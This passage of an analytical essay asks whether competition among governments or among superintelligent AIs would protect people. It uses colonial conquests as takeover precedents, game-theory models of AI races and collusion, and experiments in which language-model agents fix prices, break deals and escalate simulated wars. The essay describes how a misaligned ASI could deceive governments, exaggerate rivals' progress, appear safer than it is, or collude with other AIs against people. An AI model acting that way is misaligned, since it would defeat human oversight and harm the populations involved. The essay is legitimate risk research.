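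Residents inside the border were poorer largely because they could not travel to the big firms that paid better. Extortion does not explain the gap, since the gangs extorted money on both sides. People moving in and out account for at most 14 percent of it.

By Olson's reasoning, the gangs should have let residents commute and taken a share of the higher wages. They gave up that income to keep their enemies out. An ASI that could tell a miner from a rival's agent might not have to choose between income and security. But if any traveler could carry a device that helped a rival attack, the ASI might also close its border. Rivalry between jurisdictions, which was supposed to give people somewhere to go, would then prevent them from leaving.

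## Cases of one power exploiting rivalry among governments

If many human governments face a single ASI, the governments are the rivals and the ASI can choose among them. How much protection people get from having many governments depends on how many of them the ASI needs. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving in to the ASI, whatever the others do. The ASI has a 65 percent chance of success if it needs only one government, but almost no chance if it needs all ten.

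Having many governments therefore helps if those that refuse can still stop the ASI, for example by withholding chips or attacking its data centers. But once one government has the ASI's help, its neighbors have more to fear from refusing.

### How rivalry could help an ASI

An ASI could offer one government an advantage over another, such as better weapons or faster economic growth. A government that is losing a war or falling behind may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Native American nations bargained in a similar way with France and Britain while both empires wanted their support.

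An ASI could also settle where the rules are loosest. Suppose hosting it is worth 30 a year to a country, but it will come only if the country waives its safeguards. Waiving them creates an expected harm of 100 a year, spread equally over ten countries, including the host. The host gains 30 and bears only 10 of the harm, so it agrees, although the ten countries together lose 70. Tiebout's theory of competing towns excludes this problem by assuming that no town harms its neighbors.

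Governments' fear of falling behind could help an ASI even if the ASI offered them nothing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build an ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. An ASI that advised both governments could make this choice more likely by exaggerating each one's progress to the other.

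### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) used the European conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small AI could plausibly take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan.

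The Aztecs collected tribute from many towns that resented them. They had also surrounded the independent state of Tlaxcala, fought it for decades and cut it off from trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he arrived, failed to defeat him and then became his most important allies.

In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could probably have destroyed them. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys asked Tlaxcala, an old enemy, to unite with them against the Spaniards, and the Tlaxcalan leaders argued before refusing. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers wanted to present the conquest as a just war, so these accounts call for some caution. The Aztecs also asked the Tarascan kingdom to their west for help and got none.

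Cortés began his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that destroyed the city.

Tlaxcala came out of the war better than most of its neighbors. It kept its land and its own government, but it had to pay tribute to the Spanish crown, and epidemics killed most of its people over the following century. The Tarascans submitted to Spain in 1522, and a Spanish official executed their ruler eight years later.

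### Pizarro and the Inca civil war

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war over the throne. Pizarro arranged a meeting with Atahualpa, killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants and took him hostage. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of troops nearby, but they did not attack while the Spaniards held him.

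Atahualpa worried that the Spaniards would put his brother Huáscar on the throne, so he had him killed. He paid a ransom that included about six tons of gold, but the Spaniards executed him anyway in 1533. Huáscar's supporters then welcomed Pizarro as an ally against Atahualpa's generals and helped him take Cusco, the capital. Pizarro made another brother, Manco, emperor.

Manco rebelled in 1536, and his army besieged a far smaller force of about 200 Spaniards in Cusco. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not take the city. Thousands of Andean people fought on the Spanish side, among them the Cañari, whom Atahualpa's forces had massacred during the civil war.

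### The East India Company

The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600. In the 1750s it still held little more than a few fortified ports in India, where the Mughal Empire was breaking up into rival states. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, faced some 50,000 men under the ruler of Bengal. His commander Mir Jafar had secretly agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot.

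Mir Jafar had promised the Company more money than he could pay, so it replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law. The son-in-law resisted and found two powerful allies, the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. The Company defeated all three in 1764. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from about 20 million people, and this revenue paid for a much larger army.

In 1780 the Maratha states, Mysore and Hyderabad agreed to fight the East India Company together, and that September Mysore's army destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men. The Company persuaded Hyderabad to stay out of the war by returning a district it had taken, and in 1782 it made a separate peace with the Marathas.

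Eight years later, Hyderabad and the Marathas joined the Company in a war against Mysore, which lost half its territory. The Company conquered the rest of Mysore in 1799 and finished defeating the Marathas in 1818. Each state had gained something by siding with the Company against a familiar rival, but by then none was strong enough to resist it.

The Company also sold protection. A ruler paid it to station troops in his territory and gave up the right to make his own alliances. If he fell behind on the payments, he could lose land instead, and in 1801 Awadh gave up about half its territory. A government that relied on an ASI for its defense could become similarly dependent, unable to refuse later demands without losing its protection.

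### What the conquests show about AI

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, usually with about 1,000 men. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can conquer large regions with a tiny share of the world's resources and only modest advantages in technology and strategy. In his view, it can succeed even if it knows little about its enemies and its members are fighting one another.

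He also draws a lesson about allies, imagining people with AI advisers defeating people without them, rather than robots fighting people. By the end, the advisers are in charge and use the people who obey them to put down the rest.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that European diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity, explained the Spanish victories better than technology or strategy did. He noted that Europeans had failed to conquer most of Africa, where people were immune to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He added that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

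Kokotajlo treats the loss of so many people as roughly a 90 percent loss of strength, whereas Barnett thinks a society that suffers it can no longer organize itself at all. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests may require a time of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the extra reading had not changed his overall opinion.

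Disease cannot explain why local rulers sided with the invaders. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, a year before smallpox reached central Mexico, and no comparable epidemic helped the East India Company conquer India. The case for disease is stronger in Peru, because smallpox probably killed the old emperor and so started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

The allies' own aims are a greater problem for Kokotajlo's argument. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs and did so, with Spanish help. Calling this a conquest by 500 men ignores most of the army. An ASI that worked through human governments would likewise depend on them at first, and during that time they could turn against it, as the Tlaxcalans could have turned against the Spanish in 1520.

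Some large conquistador expeditions failed, though Kokotajlo writes that failures were few. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto spent three years in what is now the southeastern United States with about 600 men. He sided with one chiefdom against another but made no lasting conquests, and about half the expedition died.

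Conquest also continued for decades after the most famous battles. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived, and the Company needed 61 years after Plassey to defeat the Marathas. Governments facing an ASI might also have time to notice the danger, although an ASI could act much faster than a trading company. India's rulers had decades to respond and still could not hold their alliance together.

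### When holding back is the better choice

The Indian rulers faced a power already among them. Several recent models cover an earlier stage, when governments or companies choose whether to race to build an ASI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build an ASI is self-defeating. They assume, as people who favor a race do, that the first state to build one gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. An advantage that large would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the ASI would be catastrophic, and even a controlled one could let a few people overthrow their own government.

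They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives each state these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

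The result depends heavily on what a state gains by racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, each state must be at least 50 percent confident that the other will not race before it is worth holding back itself. At 12, racing is always better, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An ASI that could offer one government a large advantage over another would raise this payoff.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to be practical because an ASI project would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could also check such a project without learning much about a country's ordinary military and civilian AI. This advantage would disappear once governments and companies relied on an ASI for everyday work, so the argument is stronger before an ASI exists.

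### How costly a catastrophe must be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. If a racing state builds the superintelligence, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose $C$. Pausing makes a state's own project slower but completely safe, and that state can still win.

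When the two states are equally capable, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Both pause if each trusts the other and $C$ is at least | A state pauses even if the other races when $C$ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and states are fairly sure what building an ASI requires | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything, and states are less sure | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, and states are fairly sure | 0.8 | 5.9 |

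In the first row, a joint pause serves both states' interests if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But if $C$ is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint race is also stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Greater uncertainty about how to build an ASI makes pausing more attractive, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

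The weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states act alike, and the other conditions are the same as in the first row. The leader then pauses whenever its rival does, however small $C$ is, but the weaker state pauses with the leader only if $C$ is at least 3.6. An ASI that wanted a government to break an agreement would probably do best to approach one that had fallen behind.

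Governments act on what they believe about the danger. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent instead of 15, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. A misaligned superintelligence could therefore weaken support for a pause by appearing safer than it is.

Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments and the public have become more worried since 2023. They acknowledge that their model includes only two states and a single choice, and they expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states.

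### Why more competitors can make a race more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner but is more dangerous.

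When the number of competing firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI. Suppose five firms are equally likely to get there first. There is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whichever firm causes it. Otherwise, the winner gains 20. The winner's expected gain from success is 14 and its expected loss from catastrophe is 30, for a net loss of 16. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 30. If it stays in, it expects to lose only 27.2, ignoring its own effect on the danger, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning.

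If governments behave like these firms, more governments make a race worse, whereas in Thompson's argument more ASIs give people more places to go. The cases differ because miners can move away from an ASI that takes too much, but a global catastrophe would harm even the governments that stayed out of the race.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the same problem between the United States and China. Investors facing great uncertainty usually do better to wait, but each country may hurry because it fears the other will get there first.

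According to a summary of the firms' model by UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect. Limiting a firm's resources has mixed results because, when there are few competitors, a firm with more to spend may also spend more on safety.

### Deterrence by sabotage

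Governments may also be able to restrain one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project, perhaps with a cyberattack on its training runs or, in the extreme case, a strike on its data centers. The paper argues that major powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy to damage.

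In this case rivalry helps people. A government that gets nothing from a foreign ASI has less reason to tolerate it than the host government does, so the host's willingness to ignore the danger is not enough to protect the ASI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities, letting rivals see into them, and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack. They also want governments to track AI chips to keep them from terrorists.

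Katzke and Futerman regard the same kind of attack as one of the main dangers of a race, because it could lead to a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage also works only while an ASI depends on facilities that its enemies can find and destroy. If the ASI ran in many countries, its enemies would have to attack all of them.

An ASI might also offer rivals benefits to leave it alone. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units of value if a foreign project succeeds. Sabotage would stop the project half the time, saving 50 on average, but would bring retaliation that does 30 in damage, so the government gains 20 on average by attacking. If the ASI offers it services worth 25 to do nothing, the government does better to accept, provided it trusts the offer. The East India Company kept Hyderabad out of the war of 1780 in much the same way.

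Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison also supports their case for deterrence, since Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan if Tlaxcala had turned on him.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

Governments can also restrain an ASI by controlling chips, and in November 2026 the United States tightened its controls. American rules already limited exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions through third countries.

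A US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips a data center already owns if the center later starts serving such customers.

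Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them.

Like the global minimum tax, a penalty of this kind can remove the gain from undercutting other countries' rules. In the earlier example, a host that waived its safeguards gained 30 and bore 10 of the cost. If the United States responded with import restrictions that cost the host 25, the host would lose 5 overall and so would keep its safeguards.

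But the rule is part of the rivalry between the United States and China. Under it, access to the chips depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether an AI system is safe. It also exempts American companies from the new license requirement for the five countries, as long as exporters report the shipments. An American company that had lost control of an ASI could still send it more chips in those countries.

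The rule also gives China more reason to make its own chips. If China succeeded, the United States would lose much of its power to decide where an ASI could run. If governments resemble the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, taking computing power from one of only two main rivals could also lead that rival to spend less on safety.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include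 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories the day after the meeting. She reports that the United States and China did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signatories promised to develop common ways of testing advanced models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. All the signatories committed to meeting safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for breaking it. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation of their models also applies only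 where appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

The absence of the United States and China matters more than the number of governments that signed, because those two countries have most of the leading AI developers and an ASI could avoid the Paris commitments by settling in either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, which partly makes up for this because their promises apply to models they build in the United States. But a company can't stop its government from offering an ASI better terms.

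In September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The Paris promise to share information about serious incidents could be useful even without penalties. An ASI that set governments against one another might tell each that it alone was getting special help, or that a rival was about to overtake it. Governments could catch such lies by comparing what the ASI had told them, but they would have to do so before they relied on it for intelligence about one another. The two governments with the most reason to share this information have not agreed to do so.

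## Arguments and experiments on collusion among AI systems

People gain nothing from a second ASI that refuses to take them in. When two gangs in El Salvador agreed to stop invading each other's neighborhoods, they collected more from businesses there. Russian lords kept their serfs partly through laws that made them return one another's runaways. Thompson accepts that ASIs might also collude, and treats colluding ASIs as a single ruler. If they were patient, they could still restrain themselves because they would want people to keep producing, but people would lose the gains from competition. In the earlier example of taxed output, people keep 64 units when a rival's offer holds the tax at 20 percent, and only 25 when they cannot leave.

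Thompson does not examine how likely ASIs are to collude. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) argues that they probably would, even if they were enemies.

### How hostile powers can still agree

Ruthenis argues against trying to control several misaligned AIs by setting them against one another. Supporters of this plan reason that AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other, so some could be induced to side with people. Ruthenis replies that oligarchs who hate and fear each other still exploit the same population, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the people they exploit.

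In Ruthenis's illustration, two industrial nations want the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers the offer but meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the offer to win some other dispute, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less valuable. The rival then makes a better offer, perhaps a concession in a trade treaty, and the two nations divide the land.

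The miners would have the same problem. In the earlier example, two ASIs each take 40 a year and moving costs 10, so the second ASI can raise its income to almost 60 by undercutting the first. But the first would lose 40, so it could pay the second between 20 and 40 a year to turn the miners away, and both ASIs would be better off than if the miners moved. The miners cannot outbid the first ASI, because the two ASIs together collect 80 if nobody moves and less than 60 if everyone does.

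One commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, while native peoples chose sides and sometimes gained by choosing well. Ruthenis asked how often colonized peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The Iroquois benefited while France and Britain competed for their support, but that ended with France's defeat, not with an agreement between the two empires.

### Agreement without negotiation

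Ruthenis also gives two stronger versions of the argument, and expects something like them to happen, though the basic argument doesn't need them.

The first version relies on prediction. Ruthenis argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so ASIs that keep improving will come to reason alike. Each can then predict what the others will decide by working out what it would decide itself. An ASI that chooses to cooperate against people can infer that the others are choosing the same, even if they have never communicated. People reason differently and cannot predict ASIs in this way, so they are left out of this cooperation.

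This kind of agreement would not depend on patience. Suppose the two ASIs in the example meet only once. Each collects 40 if both keep their take at 40, and 20 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it collects 60 and the other gets nothing. An ASI that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects more from keeping to 40 if it is more than 75 percent sure that both will choose the same. An ASI that took the other's choice as already settled would always undercut. Two ASIs could reason equally well and still choose differently if one were stronger or had less use for zinc.

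In the second version, each ASI works out how to specify its own goals exactly, and together they build a successor AI that pursues a weighted mixture of those goals. They then hand over all their resources to it. No ASI has to trust a promise, because each can inspect the successor before giving up control. People who had not solved the alignment problem could not specify their own goals precisely enough to join, or check whether the successor shared them. Ruthenis concedes that one ASI might sabotage the project in its own favor, but expects ASIs to manage this at least as well as governments manage treaties.

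*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States and China each depend on a misaligned superintelligence. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty for their governments and design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 officially works for all of humanity but actually serves the two AIs, and people do not survive. The story illustrates how governments might welcome an agreement that was made against them. It is not evidence that AIs would make one, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors decided what the AIs would do.

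### Whether some AIs would take people's side

The commenter who brought up the colonial wars also accused Ruthenis of attacking a weak version of the opposing case. The commenter argued that few AIs would be completely indifferent to people, and that those sharing some human values would have those values to unite around. The fully misaligned AIs would share nothing, so any alliance among them would be one of convenience, like that between Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that this argument was stronger, but maintained that many people hold the weaker one the article had answered.

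The reply matters for exit because a single defector can ruin an agreement. An ASI that cared a little about people might admit runaways and take less from them, even if it lost income. It would only need to hold its own territory and have room for newcomers, not defeat the others. If each of five ASIs has an independent 10 percent chance of caring about people, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does. Flaws shared by all five would lower that chance. The other ASIs could also punish or attack the defector.

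Several ASIs could be safer than one for other reasons. If two ASIs were evenly matched, people who could defeat neither might still decide which one won. While people still control their AI systems, they can use one to check another's work, which may be more reliable if the two have unrelated designs. Another commenter thought collusion would be difficult at this stage anyway. Software services commonly handle one short request at a time and keep no memory of it, so an AI used this way would have little opportunity to bargain. These limits would not help against ASIs that already ruled territories.

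### Why patience supports collusion

Colluding ASIs must also resist the temptation to cheat one another. Suppose that after one of the two ASIs undercuts, the other responds the following year, and competition then leaves each with 20 a year. Keeping the agreement is worth $40/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. Breaking it is worth $60 + 20\delta/(1-\delta)$. The ASI keeps the agreement if

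$$\delta \ge \frac{60-40}{60-20} = 0.5.$$

The condition has the same form as Thompson's condition for skimming, because in both cases the ASI compares a gain today with income it would lose later. In the earlier example, an ASI skimmed 40 a year instead of stealing 100 if its discount factor was at least 0.67. Two ASIs patient enough to skim instead of steal would therefore also be patient enough to collude against their people.

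More rivals make collusion harder, because an ASI that undercuts can attract more people. With *n* equal ASIs it collects almost 30*n* in the year it breaks the agreement. If everything else stays the same, the thresholds are:

| Number of ASIs | Lowest discount factor at which collusion can last |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Competition also makes restraint less profitable. An ASI that can skim only 20 a year holds back from stealing 100 if its discount factor is at least 80/90, or 0.89. With five ASIs, any ASI patient enough to accept the competitive take is also patient enough to collude. With ten, ASIs with discount factors in the narrow range between 0.89 and 0.93 would behave as Thompson hopes, competing for people and leaving them 80 of every 100 units.

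Collusion also depends on how quickly the other ASIs notice a breach. If two ASIs need five years to notice, the threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.87. But an ASI could hardly hide a million new residents the way a shop can hide discounts for years.

An agreement to return people who flee could be worse for people than one that only limits competition over how much each ASI takes. In the earlier example, the minimum discount factor at which an ASI would skim rather than take everything rose from 0.67 to 0.92 when few people could leave. An ASI with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore skim if its neighbors took people in, but take everything if its neighbors sent most of them back.

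Patience makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. The same ASIs could instead keep competing forever, since none would have a reason to raise its take alone. Theory does not settle which outcome they would reach, so economists have begun to study how AI agents behave.

### Pricing games

Experiments usually put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of competing firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not send messages, but each saw both firms' past prices and could leave notes for itself. Each unit cost 1 to make. The price would be about 1.47 if each firm considered only the current round, and 1.92 if one owner controlled both.

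Fish and colleagues ran their pricing experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profit than when they pointed out that a lower price sells more. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so the prospect of retaliation was at least part of the cause. When they repeated the experiment in 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

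Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the conditions that should, in theory, affect collusion. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which those agents were to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
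| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Apart from the jump with three sellers, these results match the calculation above. Other experiments fit it less well. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote more about avoiding price wars. A general preference for early profit may be a much weaker instruction than a short deadline. The number of sellers also has no consistent effect. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce kept prices above the competitive level in all three runs.

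The evidence on visibility is stronger. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with two agents that charged roughly the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price cut the excess over the competitive price by about half, and so did replacing the detailed history with a summary. In a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, agents left buyers only 15 percent of the gains from trade when they saw each other's prices, but 95 percent when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds.

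Bichler and colleagues also ran one market with three sellers and one with four, using Gemini 3 Flash. The three agents repeatedly raised prices and undercut each other, while the four held the highest allowed price from round 74 onward. One run of each is too few to show how an extra seller affects pricing.

### Different models in one market

ASIs from different developers might find it harder to collude than copies of the same one. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* with cheap models from four companies. Each mix of models was run 20 times in a four-firm market lasting 200 rounds. When all four firms used the same model, Claude firms captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, Gemini firms 72 percent and DeepSeek firms 24 percent. GPT firms captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because prices usually drifted above the monopoly level.

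Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini firms and two Claude firms captured 92 percent, more than either model did alone. With one firm of each model, the figure was 2 percent, compared with an average of 40 percent in the single-model markets. That difference is no longer statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixes.

Lee's data also suggest that no threat of retaliation protected the high prices. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude firms answered a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. By Lee's calculation, a firm that undercut three others charging the monopoly price could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a simple learning algorithm priced just below a language model that was keeping its price high, and earned 71 percent of the two firms' combined profit over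 the 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped keeping its price high and prices fell.

Collusion of this kind might not last among ASIs, because they would notice the opportunity to gain by breaking it. But ASIs would presumably also be better at retaliating against any that did, so the weakness of current agents doesn't show that people would be safe.

Outsiders can sometimes break up collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and found the same effect, but weaker. A warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat. Making the firms expect to pay damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that priced at random lowered them further. Nobody could make an ASI pay damages, but an ASI outside the agreement would resemble the new seller.

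### Agents that can make deals

The firms in these games could not talk to each other, but ASIs surely could. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, language models took part in eight-round auctions and could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to agree on prices, though their instructions did not suggest it.

The testing company Andon Labs gives agents more freedom. In its simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 per drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026)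 reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money and broke 11 agreements.

These agents made and broke deals easily, but a broken deal is not necessarily good for customers. Sol's customers saved one cent and still paid 64 cents more than the drink had cost. They would have saved much more if the three agents had kept undercutting each other.

An agent may also try to control its rivals instead of cooperating with them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with stock to dictate his prices. In other Andon Labs business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An ASI that made its neighbor dependent on its power plants could likewise decide whether the neighbor took in refugees.

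Rivals in a more complicated economy do not always find a profitable arrangement. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run companies in one market for 500 simulated days. The agents managed stock, advertising and research as well as prices. In the 27 main runs, 145 of 216 companies lost money. GPT-6 Astra did best, gaining about $117,000 on average. Its rivals together did about $350,000 better than when a simple fixed policy ran Astra's company, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as profitable, but its rivals did $221,000 worse than they did against the fixed policy. Astra's result suggests that rivals can make competition less costly for one another without any agreement, although the study was not designed to test for collusion.

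### Shared resources and simulated wars

Agreement among ASIs could sometimes help people. ASIs that took from the same miners would together take too much, like the lords along the Rhine, unless they agreed on a limit. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied a similar problem with five language-model agents that fished the same lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that limit, so together they could catch 50 tons a month forever. Most models emptied the lake, and even the best kept such resources going for a full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another.

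The models in that experiment are now old, and stronger ones might manage the lake easily. They might also find it easier to agree on how to divide up people. An agreement about which ASI may tax which miners keeps several ASIs from taxing the same miner, but it harms the miners if it also stops them from moving.

In simulated conflicts between states, agents have failed to agree at all. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five models tested escalated conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered.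 Agents that fix prices in one game may therefore fight in another. The scenario probably matters a great deal, since sellers in a price war lose only profit, while a country in a crisis may fear losing everything if it backs down.

### An experiment closer to Thompson's argument

In all these experiments, language models pursued goals that people gave them in a few sentences, in small games with fixed rules. Many of the models were cheap or already out of date. The results cannot show what an ASI with its own goals and a territory would do. Customers in the pricing games could also keep their money if they disliked every price, whereas the miners have to live under one of the rulers even if they dislike them all.

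A closer test would give each agent a territory and a population that produces zinc. Every round, each agent would decide how much to take from its own people, and the people would decide whether to stay or pay to move. They would produce less when they expected to keep less. Human volunteers could play the people for real money, so that they cared about their losses. The experimenters would tell the agents only to collect as much zinc as possible, without mentioning competition or people's welfare.

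The agents would also need the options that have mattered most in history. They should be able to seize everything, close their borders, send back runaways, attack each other and exchange messages. Researchers could then change one condition at a time:

- the number of agents, including a single agent as a control
- the cost of moving
- whether agents can see each other's take and count who crosses the border
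- how many rounds the agents expect to rule
- whether one agent's instructions tell it to care about people

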